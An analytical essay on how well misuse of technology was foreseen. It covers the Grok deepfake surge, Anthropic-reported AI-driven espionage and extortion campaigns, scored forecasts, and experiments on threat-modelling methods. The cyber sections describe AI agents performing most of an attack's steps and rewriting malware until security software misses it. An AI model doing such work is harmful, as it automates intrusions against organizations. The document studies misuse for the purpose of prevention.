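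Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 Grok-generated images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate extrapolated from 101 images, not a minimum. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud examined the images of apparent minors by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. That rate is less than a third as high, but it comes from a slightly earlier period and uses a different definition. These counts exclude what people made in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's standalone app.

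Even the lowest estimate is far larger than earlier collections. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, although a video takes more work to make than an image.

X's own count was far smaller. It had removed 126 posts by 6 March, after reports from users in Canada, that it identified as child abuse material or intimate images shared without consent. X had about 8.8 million daily users there. xAI told the commissioner it had no reliable way to produce a count for the standalone app, so a regulator who relied on the companies' figures would have had almost no idea of the scale.

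#### What xAI had expected

xAI had anticipated that people might misuse its system. Its terms forbade sexualizing children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner", and it told the commissioner that it filtered both requests and outputs. In its privacy impact assessment, an internal document on the risks of handling personal data, xAI noted that someone could use the system to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. To discourage this, it limited how many requests people could make without logging in, so that a bad actor would probably need an account that xAI could close.

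Taking those safeguards into account, xAI rated the risk from periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as "low." The commissioner found that xAI had not considered what would happen if a large number of users made them. The company expected some users to try but greatly underestimated their share. Closing accounts is a sensible defense against a few persistent offenders, but it works poorly when many people misuse the system.

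X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocuous-sounding words. Some people did this, but Conger and colleagues describe many who asked directly for what they wanted. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's partial sample came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each, and more than half showed someone in minimal attire. He did not break down the sexualized images by user, so a smaller group may have made many of them, but it is unlikely that the problem was confined to a few determined adversaries.

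The share of X's users who attempted misuse was also not fixed. The number of images rose fourteenfold in days, after the company added an editing button to other people's photographs and its owner joked about the results. Designers who estimate misuse from how people behaved before a feature existed will miss this kind of change.

xAI also did not separately assess the @Grok account, arguing that it merely offered "an alternative means of access" to existing services. That is true of the data processing, but the account can do more harm, because an image posted under a woman's own photograph, where her friends and colleagues can see it, can hurt her more than a file on a stranger's computer. Bouchaud found that when people mentioned @Grok in a reply, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5% of the time.

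The European Union requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports to the EU. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item".

#### From underestimated to known

Before the surge, then, the designers had imagined misusers but underestimated them. That description doesn't fit what happened from 28 December, when X and xAI, by their own account, learned of the problem and began to investigate. They introduced their main technical restrictions on 8 January. All of the 4.4 million images that Conger and colleagues counted date from after the companies learned of the problem.

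The restrictions blocked @Grok from making sexualized images of identifiable people and limited its image tools to paying users. They seem to have helped. The commissioner cites figures from Bouchaud's organization that show the share of images with people in minimal attire falling from over half to nearly 10% by mid-January, though some of the novelty may also have worn off. The companies told the commissioner that they had extended the blocks to the app and website on 14 January, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not apply there.

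X later said that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the original total. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok had still made sexualized images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

Vergnolle thinks underestimation is too kind an explanation. She argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X's head of product also announced record engagement in early January, without mentioning the images. Given this evidence, xAI probably put little effort into checking whether its "low" rating was right, but the evidence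 does not show that anyone there expected millions of images and decided to accept them.

Not all of this was clearly misuse, which by definition goes against the developer's stated purpose. xAI had chosen to offer sexual content, and its rule against pornographic likenesses did not clearly cover pictures of people in bikinis. X announced only in mid-January that @Grok would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, so some of the pictures that distressed women in the first week of January may have been within the rules. Predicting bad users' behavior more accurately would not have helped much in those cases, because the problem was partly what the company considered acceptable use.

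#### What regulators found

The Canadian commissioner reached the firmest conclusions, finding in June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law by making sexualized deepfakes without the subjects' consent. He also found that they could have built in strong safeguards from the start at comparable cost. The companies disagreed and said users were primarily responsible for what they generated. They refused to suspend the image tool but agreed to other recommendations, including annual outside audits. In a news release, the commissioner asked for a law that would let him impose fines and issue orders.

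Europe has been slower. The British regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. The investigation was still open in October, by which time Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and had not found a breach. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. The Commission had not decided the case by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

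### The espionage campaign and its successors

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to carry out cyberattacks largely autonomously. According to the training company AI CERTs, Anthropic found that Claude Code had performed up to 90% of the tactical steps. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, meaning a model that can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one.

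If people do only a tenth of the work, the same staff could in principle run ten times as many attacks. The real gain is probably smaller, since choosing targets and judging what is worth stealing may take longer than the steps a machine can do. In the formula for expected harm, automation mainly raises the number of attempts per misuser.

AI CERTs also mentions researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation. Anthropic held the records, investigated the case and sells the model, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as a step. The figure is therefore less certain than the estimates for Grok, whose images outsiders could collect and count themselves, though none of this is a reason to think the campaign did not happen.

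Anthropic knew before the November case that hackers would try to use Claude. In its second threat report of 2025, published in August, it called its safeguards "generally effective" but said that cybercriminals and others "continually attempt to find ways around them". If Anthropic underestimated anything, it was probably how much of an attack the model could carry out once somebody had organized the work.

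By September 2026 this way of working had, in Anthropic's words, "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of it. This suggests that the method soon spread beyond one well-funded group, though it doesn't show that most hackers work this way, because Anthropic investigates the cases that stand out.

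One of the new cases was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic linked to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The operators used AI for work ranging from researching targets to sorting stolen data. When security software recognized one of their tools, AI agents altered the tool until the software no longer recognized it. In the past, attackers had to spend time and money responding to each new detection, and Anthropic fears that defenders are losing this advantage to attackers.

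Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. In other break-ins, the criminals stole victims' credentials for AI services and used one set for about three weeks to attack other organizations. During that time, they would have looked like a legitimate business to the AI company, so even perfect vetting of customers would not have kept them out.

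These cases also create a problem for safety frameworks that sort misusers by skill and resources. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. It concluded from its study of the 832 accounts that what set the most dangerous users apart was "orchestration", meaning how they organized the AI's work, rather than technical skill. CyberScoop notes that the September cases include an operation by Chinese undergraduates that produced exploits, which are ways of taking advantage of software flaws. An assessment of an attacker's abilities that was accurate in 2024 may now be wrong, because the model supplies much of the skill.

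Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. The safeguards may have deterred the attackers, or the attackers may not have needed a stronger model.

In May 2026 Google reported that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case it had identified. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this. If so, counts of victims will not include the attack, even though the attacker had the intention, the tool and a plan.

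## Dated forecasts of misuse compared with what happened

Companies such as xAI had some idea of who would misuse their systems, but they seldom published dated forecasts. Outside experts have published several, and OpenAI published one in some detail, so these forecasts can be compared with what happened.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed nineteen kinds of misuse that threatened computers, people's physical safety or politics. The list grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The paper considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so February 2023 is a reasonable date by which to judge its list. But Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". The University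 of Cambridge was less cautious in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. It told the public that they were forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade, which would make the deadline 2028.

The second list came from a workshop that University College London held in February 2019. Thirty-one people from universities, companies, the police and government rated eighteen crimes that AI might make possible within the next fifteen years. The university announced the results in *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

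Neither group gave probabilities. If they had, one could calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the harm happened, 0 if it did not). Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to AI-assisted hacking, which happens, and 10% to attacks by cleaning robots, which do not. The squared gaps are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.1² = 0.01, so the score is 0.025, where lower is better. Someone who said 50% to both would score 0.25, and a pessimist who was certain of both would score 0.5, so the method penalizes false alarms as well as misses. Without probabilities, the forecasts can only be judged roughly, and a long list will include some correct forecasts simply because it is long.

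### Hacking came later than expected

Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use AI to find software flaws, write code to exploit them, choose victims and avoid detection. They expected this to let more people carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. They also thought that chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations. AI companies' threat reports show that all of this has since happened in some form.

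Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a Google service that checks it with more than sixty security tools. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues predicted that an attacker could use this feedback, with AI's help, to find the version of a malicious program that best escaped detection. The Russian espionage operation that Anthropic reported in 2026 relied on the same kind of trial and error. Brundage and colleagues also listed extracting the workings of a company's model by sending it many inputs, which is close to what AI companies now call distillation.

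The timing was less accurate. In early 2018 the researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but thought one was likely soon. They cited a 2017 survey in which 62% of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Nobody can say whether that majority was right because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, it is hard to tell whether a successful phishing campaign (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) relied on AI, human labour or simple automation.

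The clearest cases in the companies' reports date from 2025 and 2026, at least two years after the five-year period ended. Google reported its first apparently AI-assisted zero-day exploit only in May 2026. Some earlier attacks probably went unnoticed, so the true delay may be shorter.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text for a page or more. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, so it released only a small version. Three of the seven people who wrote the announcement (Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) had also worked on the 2018 report. This is one of the few cases where a company changed a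 release because of misuse it had imagined but not yet seen.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns during training.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Four kinds of misuse it feared |
| May | 355 million | Other groups could already train a similar model |
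| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Research in between gave some support to the original fear. In August, OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. However, a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, and readers can believe an article is genuine without being persuaded by it.

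OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorted possible misusers into three tiers and concluded that the threat from the least skilled was "not as immediate as we previously thought". As a forecast about GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI's earlier warning was a false alarm.

That verdict is weaker than it looks. The full model was not public while OpenAI was looking for misuse, and the 774-million version had been out for less than three months. OpenAI would also have struggled to notice misuse. The best automatic detectors of machine-written text had accuracy rates in the low to mid-90s, and OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9%. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time. It would catch 950 of them but also flag 49,950 genuine posts, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would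 be machine-written. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it could not be aware of every threat.

The delay may also have prevented some misuse, but this seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because GPT-2 was still too unreliable to be very useful for it. It needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable. A spammer who has to read and discard every second message saves little effort over copying an old one. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable. Its later reports on scams and influence operations support this, and show that the kinds of misuse it had warned about did occur, but several years after the warning.

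According to MIT Technology Review, some people at the time thought withholding the model was a sensible precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some still recommend releasing models in stages, but also gives an example of how this can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. The model itself leaked twelve days later, which left almost no time to study how people might misuse it.

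### Deepfakes in elections

The 2018 report described personalized messages to voters in swing districts and faked videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. Before the 2024 elections, officials and commentators in many countries gave similar warnings, but few said how many fakes they expected or what outcome would prove them wrong.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count by Poynter for that year's US midterm elections. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, which must therefore have been less than about $63,000. By this measure, anyone who expected a large amount of AI-made advertising in the 2024 campaign was two years early. The comparison leaves out unpaid posts and other countries, so it does not show whether the broader warnings about 2024 were wrong.

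Most of the 2026 advertising may not have been misuse either. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reported uses ranging from replacing stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. These figures do not show whether a fake changed anyone's vote.

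The forecasters had mostly worried about foreign states, criminals and anonymous trolls, but much of the money in 2026 came from established political groups. About 90% of these groups' AI-made advertisements were from the Republican side. The groups spent openly, so a threat model built around hidden foreign accounts would not have covered them.

### The victims the forecasters overlooked

By the time Brundage and colleagues finished their report, people on Reddit had begun putting real people's faces into pornographic videos. The report discusses the videos in one paragraph, as an early sign that the public might stop believing what it sees, and does not discuss how they affected the people whose faces were used. Its nineteen kinds of misuse do not include making sexual images of real people, though such images made up nearly all deepfakes online by 2019.

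The London workshop ranked audio and video impersonation first among its eighteen crimes. The delegates imagined a swindler who poses as someone's child on a video call and asks an elderly parent for money, a caller who gains access to a secure system by impersonating someone, and faked videos that discredit public figures. They were right that impersonation would become a serious problem. They expected fakes of public figures to serve mainly political ends, but scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram use such fakes to steal money. It is still unclear whether impersonation is the most serious of the eighteen crimes, because nobody has comparable counts for the others and the fifteen-year forecast period runs until 2034.

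The workshop's account of impersonation does not mention sexual images. The workshop came closest to the subject when discussing blackmail, where it suggested that AI might fabricate compromising evidence. It placed AI-assisted stalking, a category that also covered domestic abuse, in the lowest group. The delegates rated the harm as low because each crime targets one person and they saw no way to commit it on a large scale, though they did not consider such crimes trivial.

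The scoring method made that judgment decisive. Groups of delegates rated each crime on four scales: harm, profit to the criminal, achievability and difficulty of stopping it. The organizers added harm to profit, added achievability to difficulty of stopping, and took the smaller sum as the final score. A hypothetical crime might score +2 for achievability and +1 for difficulty of stopping, but −2 for harm and −1 for profit. Its sums would be 3 and −3, so its final score would be −3. A crime that is very easy to commit and very hard to stop can therefore rank near the bottom if the raters think it does little harm.

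The delegates seem to have expected large-scale misuse to come from one criminal reaching many victims. With Grok, it came from a very large number of people who each made a few images.

The forecasters' professions may explain part of the gap. The Oxford workshop brought together specialists in drones, hacking and terrorism, and the London one included people from the police, defence, finance, retail and universities. They were good at imagining threats to the things they protected. Marconi similarly foresaw that people might steal the power he hoped to send by wireless. Both groups missed this harm without idealizing users, since they had met solely to imagine bad ones.

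### Attacks that have not come

Both groups expected terrorists to use robots. In one scenario from 2018, a cleaning robot of a common brand joins the other robots in a German ministry, sweeps the corridors and then explodes, killing the finance minister. The London delegates ranked the use of driverless vehicles as weapons among the six crimes that worried them most.

No such attack was known by February 2023, when the 2018 scenario's five-year limit ended, so the scenario was a false alarm. The London forecast runs until 2034. Terrorists already had easier methods, as the delegates recognized. An attacker can drive an ordinary car into a crowd, but would first have to defeat the safety systems of a driverless one. Groups such as Islamic State had also used human-piloted drones before 2018. A forecaster who asks only whether AI could do a job for a criminal will overpredict misuse, because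 criminals compare AI with the methods they already have.

The nineteen kinds of misuse in the 2018 report do not include biological weapons, but these became a leading concern once language models did well on tests of biological knowledge. Researchers and policy experts warned that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that had previously required training. But a model may answer written questions better than an expert and still give limited help to a novice who does not know what to ask or how to use a pipette.

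Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks. Earlier hands-on studies were usually short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which makes it unlikely that they chose a convenient analysis afterwards.

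However, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, so its finding of no significant difference does not show that AI made no difference. Suppose that it had two equal groups of about 76 people and that a hypothetical 20% succeeded without AI. A success rate of 30% with AI would not have been significantly higher by the usual test. The AI group would have needed a rate of about 34%.

The result also concerns models that are now more than a year old, and stronger ones have followed. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. That was a decision about precautions, and it does not show that a novice has made or could make a weapon with the model's help. The warning was premature for the models of mid-2025, and it is still unclear whether it is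 correct for today's.

### Earlier alarms about new media

Writers on unforeseen harms can easily forget how many predicted harms never happened. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) collects examples going back to ancient Greece, where philosophers worried about what writing would do to society. In the eighteenth century, critics feared that novels would cause reading addiction and immoral behaviour.

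In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She linked the habit to nervousness and poor sleep. Many parents today would rather their children listened to radio plays than used their phones. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment and helped bring about restrictions on them, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Critics later blamed television, then video games.

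Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular, and people grow alarmed about its effect on the young.
2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Before they reach useful conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the alarm moves on to that.

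If every new medium attracts warnings of disaster, somebody will have "predicted" whatever harm follows, so one accurate warning is little evidence of good judgment. This is a serious objection to any history made up only of misses. Several of the failed alarms came from doctors and officials, so expertise did not guarantee accuracy.

The record is weaker evidence against forecasts of misuse, because nearly all of Orben's examples concern ordinary use by children. Preston did not fear that someone would use radio to hurt people, though Father Coughlin was doing roughly that in the same years. The panics show that people often exaggerate a medium's effects on its audience, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings about fraudsters, propagandists or spies are wrong.

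A fear can fade without being disproved. Orben cites an early study of television that found no increase in children's aggression, which is some evidence against that fear. But worries about radio may have died out largely because the next generation was used to it. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. This can lead later readers to judge an old alarm false simply because the technology feels harmless to them. According to the paper, its findings do not rule out that an innovation could be truly dangerous.

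*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea of panic cycles to AI and suggests that some present concerns will subside in the same way. It also argues that deepfake blackmail raises no new moral question, because everyone already knows that deceiving people to coerce them is wrong. That is true, but an old crime can still have many more victims when it becomes easier to commit, and a forecaster needs to know how many more there will be.

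Policymakers also can't simply wait for the evidence. Orben draws on David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, society has adapted to the technology and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Policymakers who act early have to rely on forecasts, some of which will predict harms that never occur.

### The results

The table scores each forecast as of the date the forecaster implied, or as of the end of 2026 if that date is still to come or the forecaster gave no date.

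| Forecast | Who made it, and when | Judged by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps attackers find flaws and evade detection | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | February 2023 | Hit, but late |
| Attackers use AI within a year | 62% of those surveyed at Black Hat, 2017 | 2018 | Undecided |
| Terrorists turn service robots into weapons | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | February 2023 | False alarm |
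| Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | London workshop, February 2019 | 2034 | Undecided |
| People use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI, February 2019 | November 2019 | False alarm for GPT-2, hit for later models |
| Criminals impersonate people with faked audio and video | London workshop, February 2019 | 2034 | Hit; its first place in the ranking is undecided |
| Great numbers of people make sexual images of others | On neither expert list | End of 2026 | Miss |
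| Deepfakes mislead voters in the 2024 elections | Many officials and commentators | End of 2024 | Undecided; early for American advertising |
| AI coaches novices through dangerous laboratory work | Researchers and policy experts, by 2025 | No date given | False alarm for mid-2025 models, undecided since |
| Radio crime dramas harm children's health | Preston, 1941 | No date given | Probably a false alarm, but not about misuse |

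A success rate calculated from these rows would be misleading. The forecasts are well-known ones rather than a fair sample, and their scope may range from a single scenario to most of cybercrime.

The forecasters were mostly right about the kinds of misuse, partly because they listed so many. They were worse at timing, and in their clearest errors they predicted misuse too early. They tended to date a misuse from when a demonstration showed it was possible, but misusers waited until the technology was cheaper or more reliable than what they already had. The exception is sexual deepfakes, which amateurs made sooner than the experts expected.

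Forecasts of the scale of misuse are almost impossible to score because hardly any included a number. Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use of AI to grow along with its overall use. They were right, but they would have been equally right if misuse had been ten or a thousand times larger. xAI came closest to forecasting scale when it privately rated the risk from sexualized deepfakes as "low", which was badly wrong.

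The experts' most consequential error was about who would do the harm and who would suffer it. They thought mostly about skilled criminals, terrorists and governments targeting institutions, voters and people with money, and far less about men with no particular skill who wanted naked pictures of women they knew.

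## Experiments on methods for anticipating misuse

Experts who meet to imagine misuse can still overlook its most common victims, as the London workshop did with sexual deepfakes. Several techniques are meant to help people think of such harms, and researchers have tested some of them with students, engineers and computer scientists. In a typical experiment, one group uses the technique, another does something else, and the researchers count what each group writes down.

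### Imagining that the project has already failed

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed badly and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the exercise in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. His main evidence was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it.

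Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that they only counted the reasons and did not assess whether they were any good. If someone lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, and the extra three are far-fetched, that person predicts no better and has three more false alarms to deal with.

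The misquotation has spread. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, relies on Klein's article when it tells readers that the method improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. The report is more useful as a manual. It describes roughly these steps:

1. A senior member of the team explains the plan.
2. The leader announces that it is now far in the future and the project was a disaster.
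3. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone and in silence, for up to 20 minutes.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, until nobody has any left.
5. The whole group works out what to do about each reason.

The silence stops the most talkative people from setting the agenda. Supposing that the project has failed also lets people criticize the plan without seeming disloyal. EFCOG suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. A team worried about misuse could change the second step by having the leader announce that somebody has used the product to hurt a stranger and ask who did it and how. None of the pre-mortem experiments described here used a prompt like that.

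EFCOG's own data come from 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, where participants identified 1,232 risks in sessions of about three hours. Of 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 313 (74%) came from a pre-mortem. Later reviews could add only risks that the pre-mortem had missed, so any reasonable method might have done well if it had come first. EFCOG also did not report how many of the risks materialized.

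Controlled experiments have mostly measured people's confidence in a plan. *The premortem* describes one from 2010, in which Veinott and colleagues divided 178 university students among five conditions and asked them to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a pre-mortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons.

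Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan in the form of an email, which said that their university might have suffered a security breach and that they had five days to change their passwords or lose access. Some students did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed. Others imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the others, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no significant difference.

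Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan deserved less confidence, and neither experiment could show that it did. The password email reads much like the messages thieves send to steal passwords, so a student thinking about misuse might have objected that criminals could copy it. Keysor and colleagues measured how confident the students were and how well they thought they understood the plan, but not whether anyone raised this objection.

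### Misuse cases and attack trees

Security engineers have methods that start from an attacker. One of them, the misuse case, is a short structured story about someone who uses a product's functions to do harm. It follows the format of a use case, which software designers write to describe what an ordinary user does. It also adds "capture points", where the maker could prevent or detect the harm. The invented example below is about a key finder, a small tag whose position appears on its owner's phone.

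| Part of the misuse case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The owner opens the app to find lost keys |
| Misuser | A man whose former partner has moved and not told him where |
| What he wants | Her new address |
| What he has | Two minutes alone with her car, and no technical skill |
| What he does | Registers a tag in his own name, hides it under a seat and checks the app that night |
| Harm | He can find her at home |
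| Capture points | Her phone warns her that an unknown tag is travelling with her; the tag beeps after some hours away from its owner's phone |
| His likely response | He removes the tag's speaker |

The response belongs in the story because safeguards can fail when the misuser adapts, which Twitter's designers apparently overlooked when they hid list notifications.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. For the same man, it might begin like this:

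- Learn where she lives
  - Hide a tag among her belongings
    - In her car
    - In her child's school bag
  - Read her location from an account they used to share
  - Follow her home from work

Any one of these branches would be enough. If a branch requires several steps, the tree marks them all as necessary. To use the car, for instance, he must both get into it and hide the tag where she will not find it.

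Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre compared attack trees and misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen write in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* that the results suggest attack trees may help people identify more threats, but that Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports a later experiment with practitioners at their workplaces. People again tended to find more threats with attack trees, while misuse cases encouraged them to find threats associated with earlier stages of development.

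Attack trees may produce more threats because each branch prompts analysts to add another. Some of the extra branches will be useless to the designer. The maker of a key finder, for example, can do nothing about a man who follows someone home from work. Misuse cases yield fewer threats, but they require the team to describe a particular person and motive, which the idealized-user assumption leaves out. They may therefore suit this problem better, although the experiments did not test that.

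### Checklists and the threats that analysts miss

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed, is named after six kinds of threat. The examples again concern the key finder.

| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief logs in with the owner's password |
| Tampering | A hacker alters the stored positions |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A user denies having registered a tag, and no record contradicts him |
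| Information disclosure | An employee looks up where a customer has been |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the service so that nobody can find their keys |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer gains an administrator's powers |

The analyst first draws a diagram of the system's users, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that flows between them. The possible threats depend on the part. Users can be involved in spoofing and repudiation, stores and flows are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and programs are open to all of these and to elevation of privilege. For each combination of part and threat, the analyst works through a published catalogue of more specific threats, discards those that cannot apply, and writes up the rest, often as misuse cases.

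Scandariato and colleagues measured how well this works. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students analysed an online newspaper publishing system in teams of three to five, with no comparison group. In the first two years, the ten teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task, and two experts then checked their reports.

| Average per team | Number of threats |
|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 21 |
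| Reported in error | 5 |
| Overlooked | 39 |

About 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but on average a team found only 36% of the threats it should have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with more security built in and found 31%. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students did not seem to realize how much they had missed.

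This study is unusual in counting both misses and false alarms, but the experts judged the reports against the published catalogue, which the students had in front of them. A harm missing from the catalogue therefore could not count as a miss. The misses that were counted show that students failed to work through a very long list, and are weak evidence of how well they could imagine threats. Scandariato and colleagues thought the number of threats had overwhelmed the students.

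A checklist built around people who break into a system does not point clearly to people who use it as designed, so an analyst might miss the man with the key finder. He uses his own account, and the tag reports its position to its registered owner, as its makers intended. An analyst could still list this as information disclosure. The Russian agency that bought Facebook advertisements would be similarly easy to miss.

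Analysts also narrow the search by stating assumptions. One student team assumed that the publisher had unlimited storage, which ruled out some ways of overloading the system. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) notes that assumptions significantly affect what an analysis covers. Limiting the scope is often sensible because nobody can examine everything, but an assumption such as "all account holders are genuine customers" would exclude most misusers from the analysis.

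Whether analysts look for threats part by part or interaction by interaction doesn't seem to matter much. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 master's students analyse a diagram of a home monitoring system. Some examined each part separately, and others examined each interaction between parts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many correct threats they found per hour or in the share of their threats that were correct, though the experiment did not establish that the variants were equivalent.

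Professionals may do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention a case study by Stevens and colleagues in which 25 practitioners learned a risk analysis technique of military origin and produced very accurate results. But 73% of the software engineering studies they reviewed, most of which were replications, had only academic participants.

### Tools that suggest harms to developers

The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no collection of common problems to consult. Some of that research team then built one. *Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that shows short summaries of harms technology has already caused, each on its own card with a link to the original article.

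Blip collected 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality from four technology magazines. One program discarded articles whose titles did not suggest a harm. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then checked the text of the rest, which left 2,616 articles. It summarized the harm in each and assigned it to one of ten areas of life, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 accurate. GPT-3.5 chose the right area only 38% of the time, partly because the areas overlap. Current models would probably do better.

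Nine researchers who worked on these technologies listed every undesirable consequence they could think of in their field, then searched online for more, and finally used Blip. They had up to 15 minutes for each stage.

| Stage | New consequences listed (average) | Time taken (average) |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6.11 | 7.5 minutes |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 minutes |
| Blip | 7.00 | 10.5 minutes |

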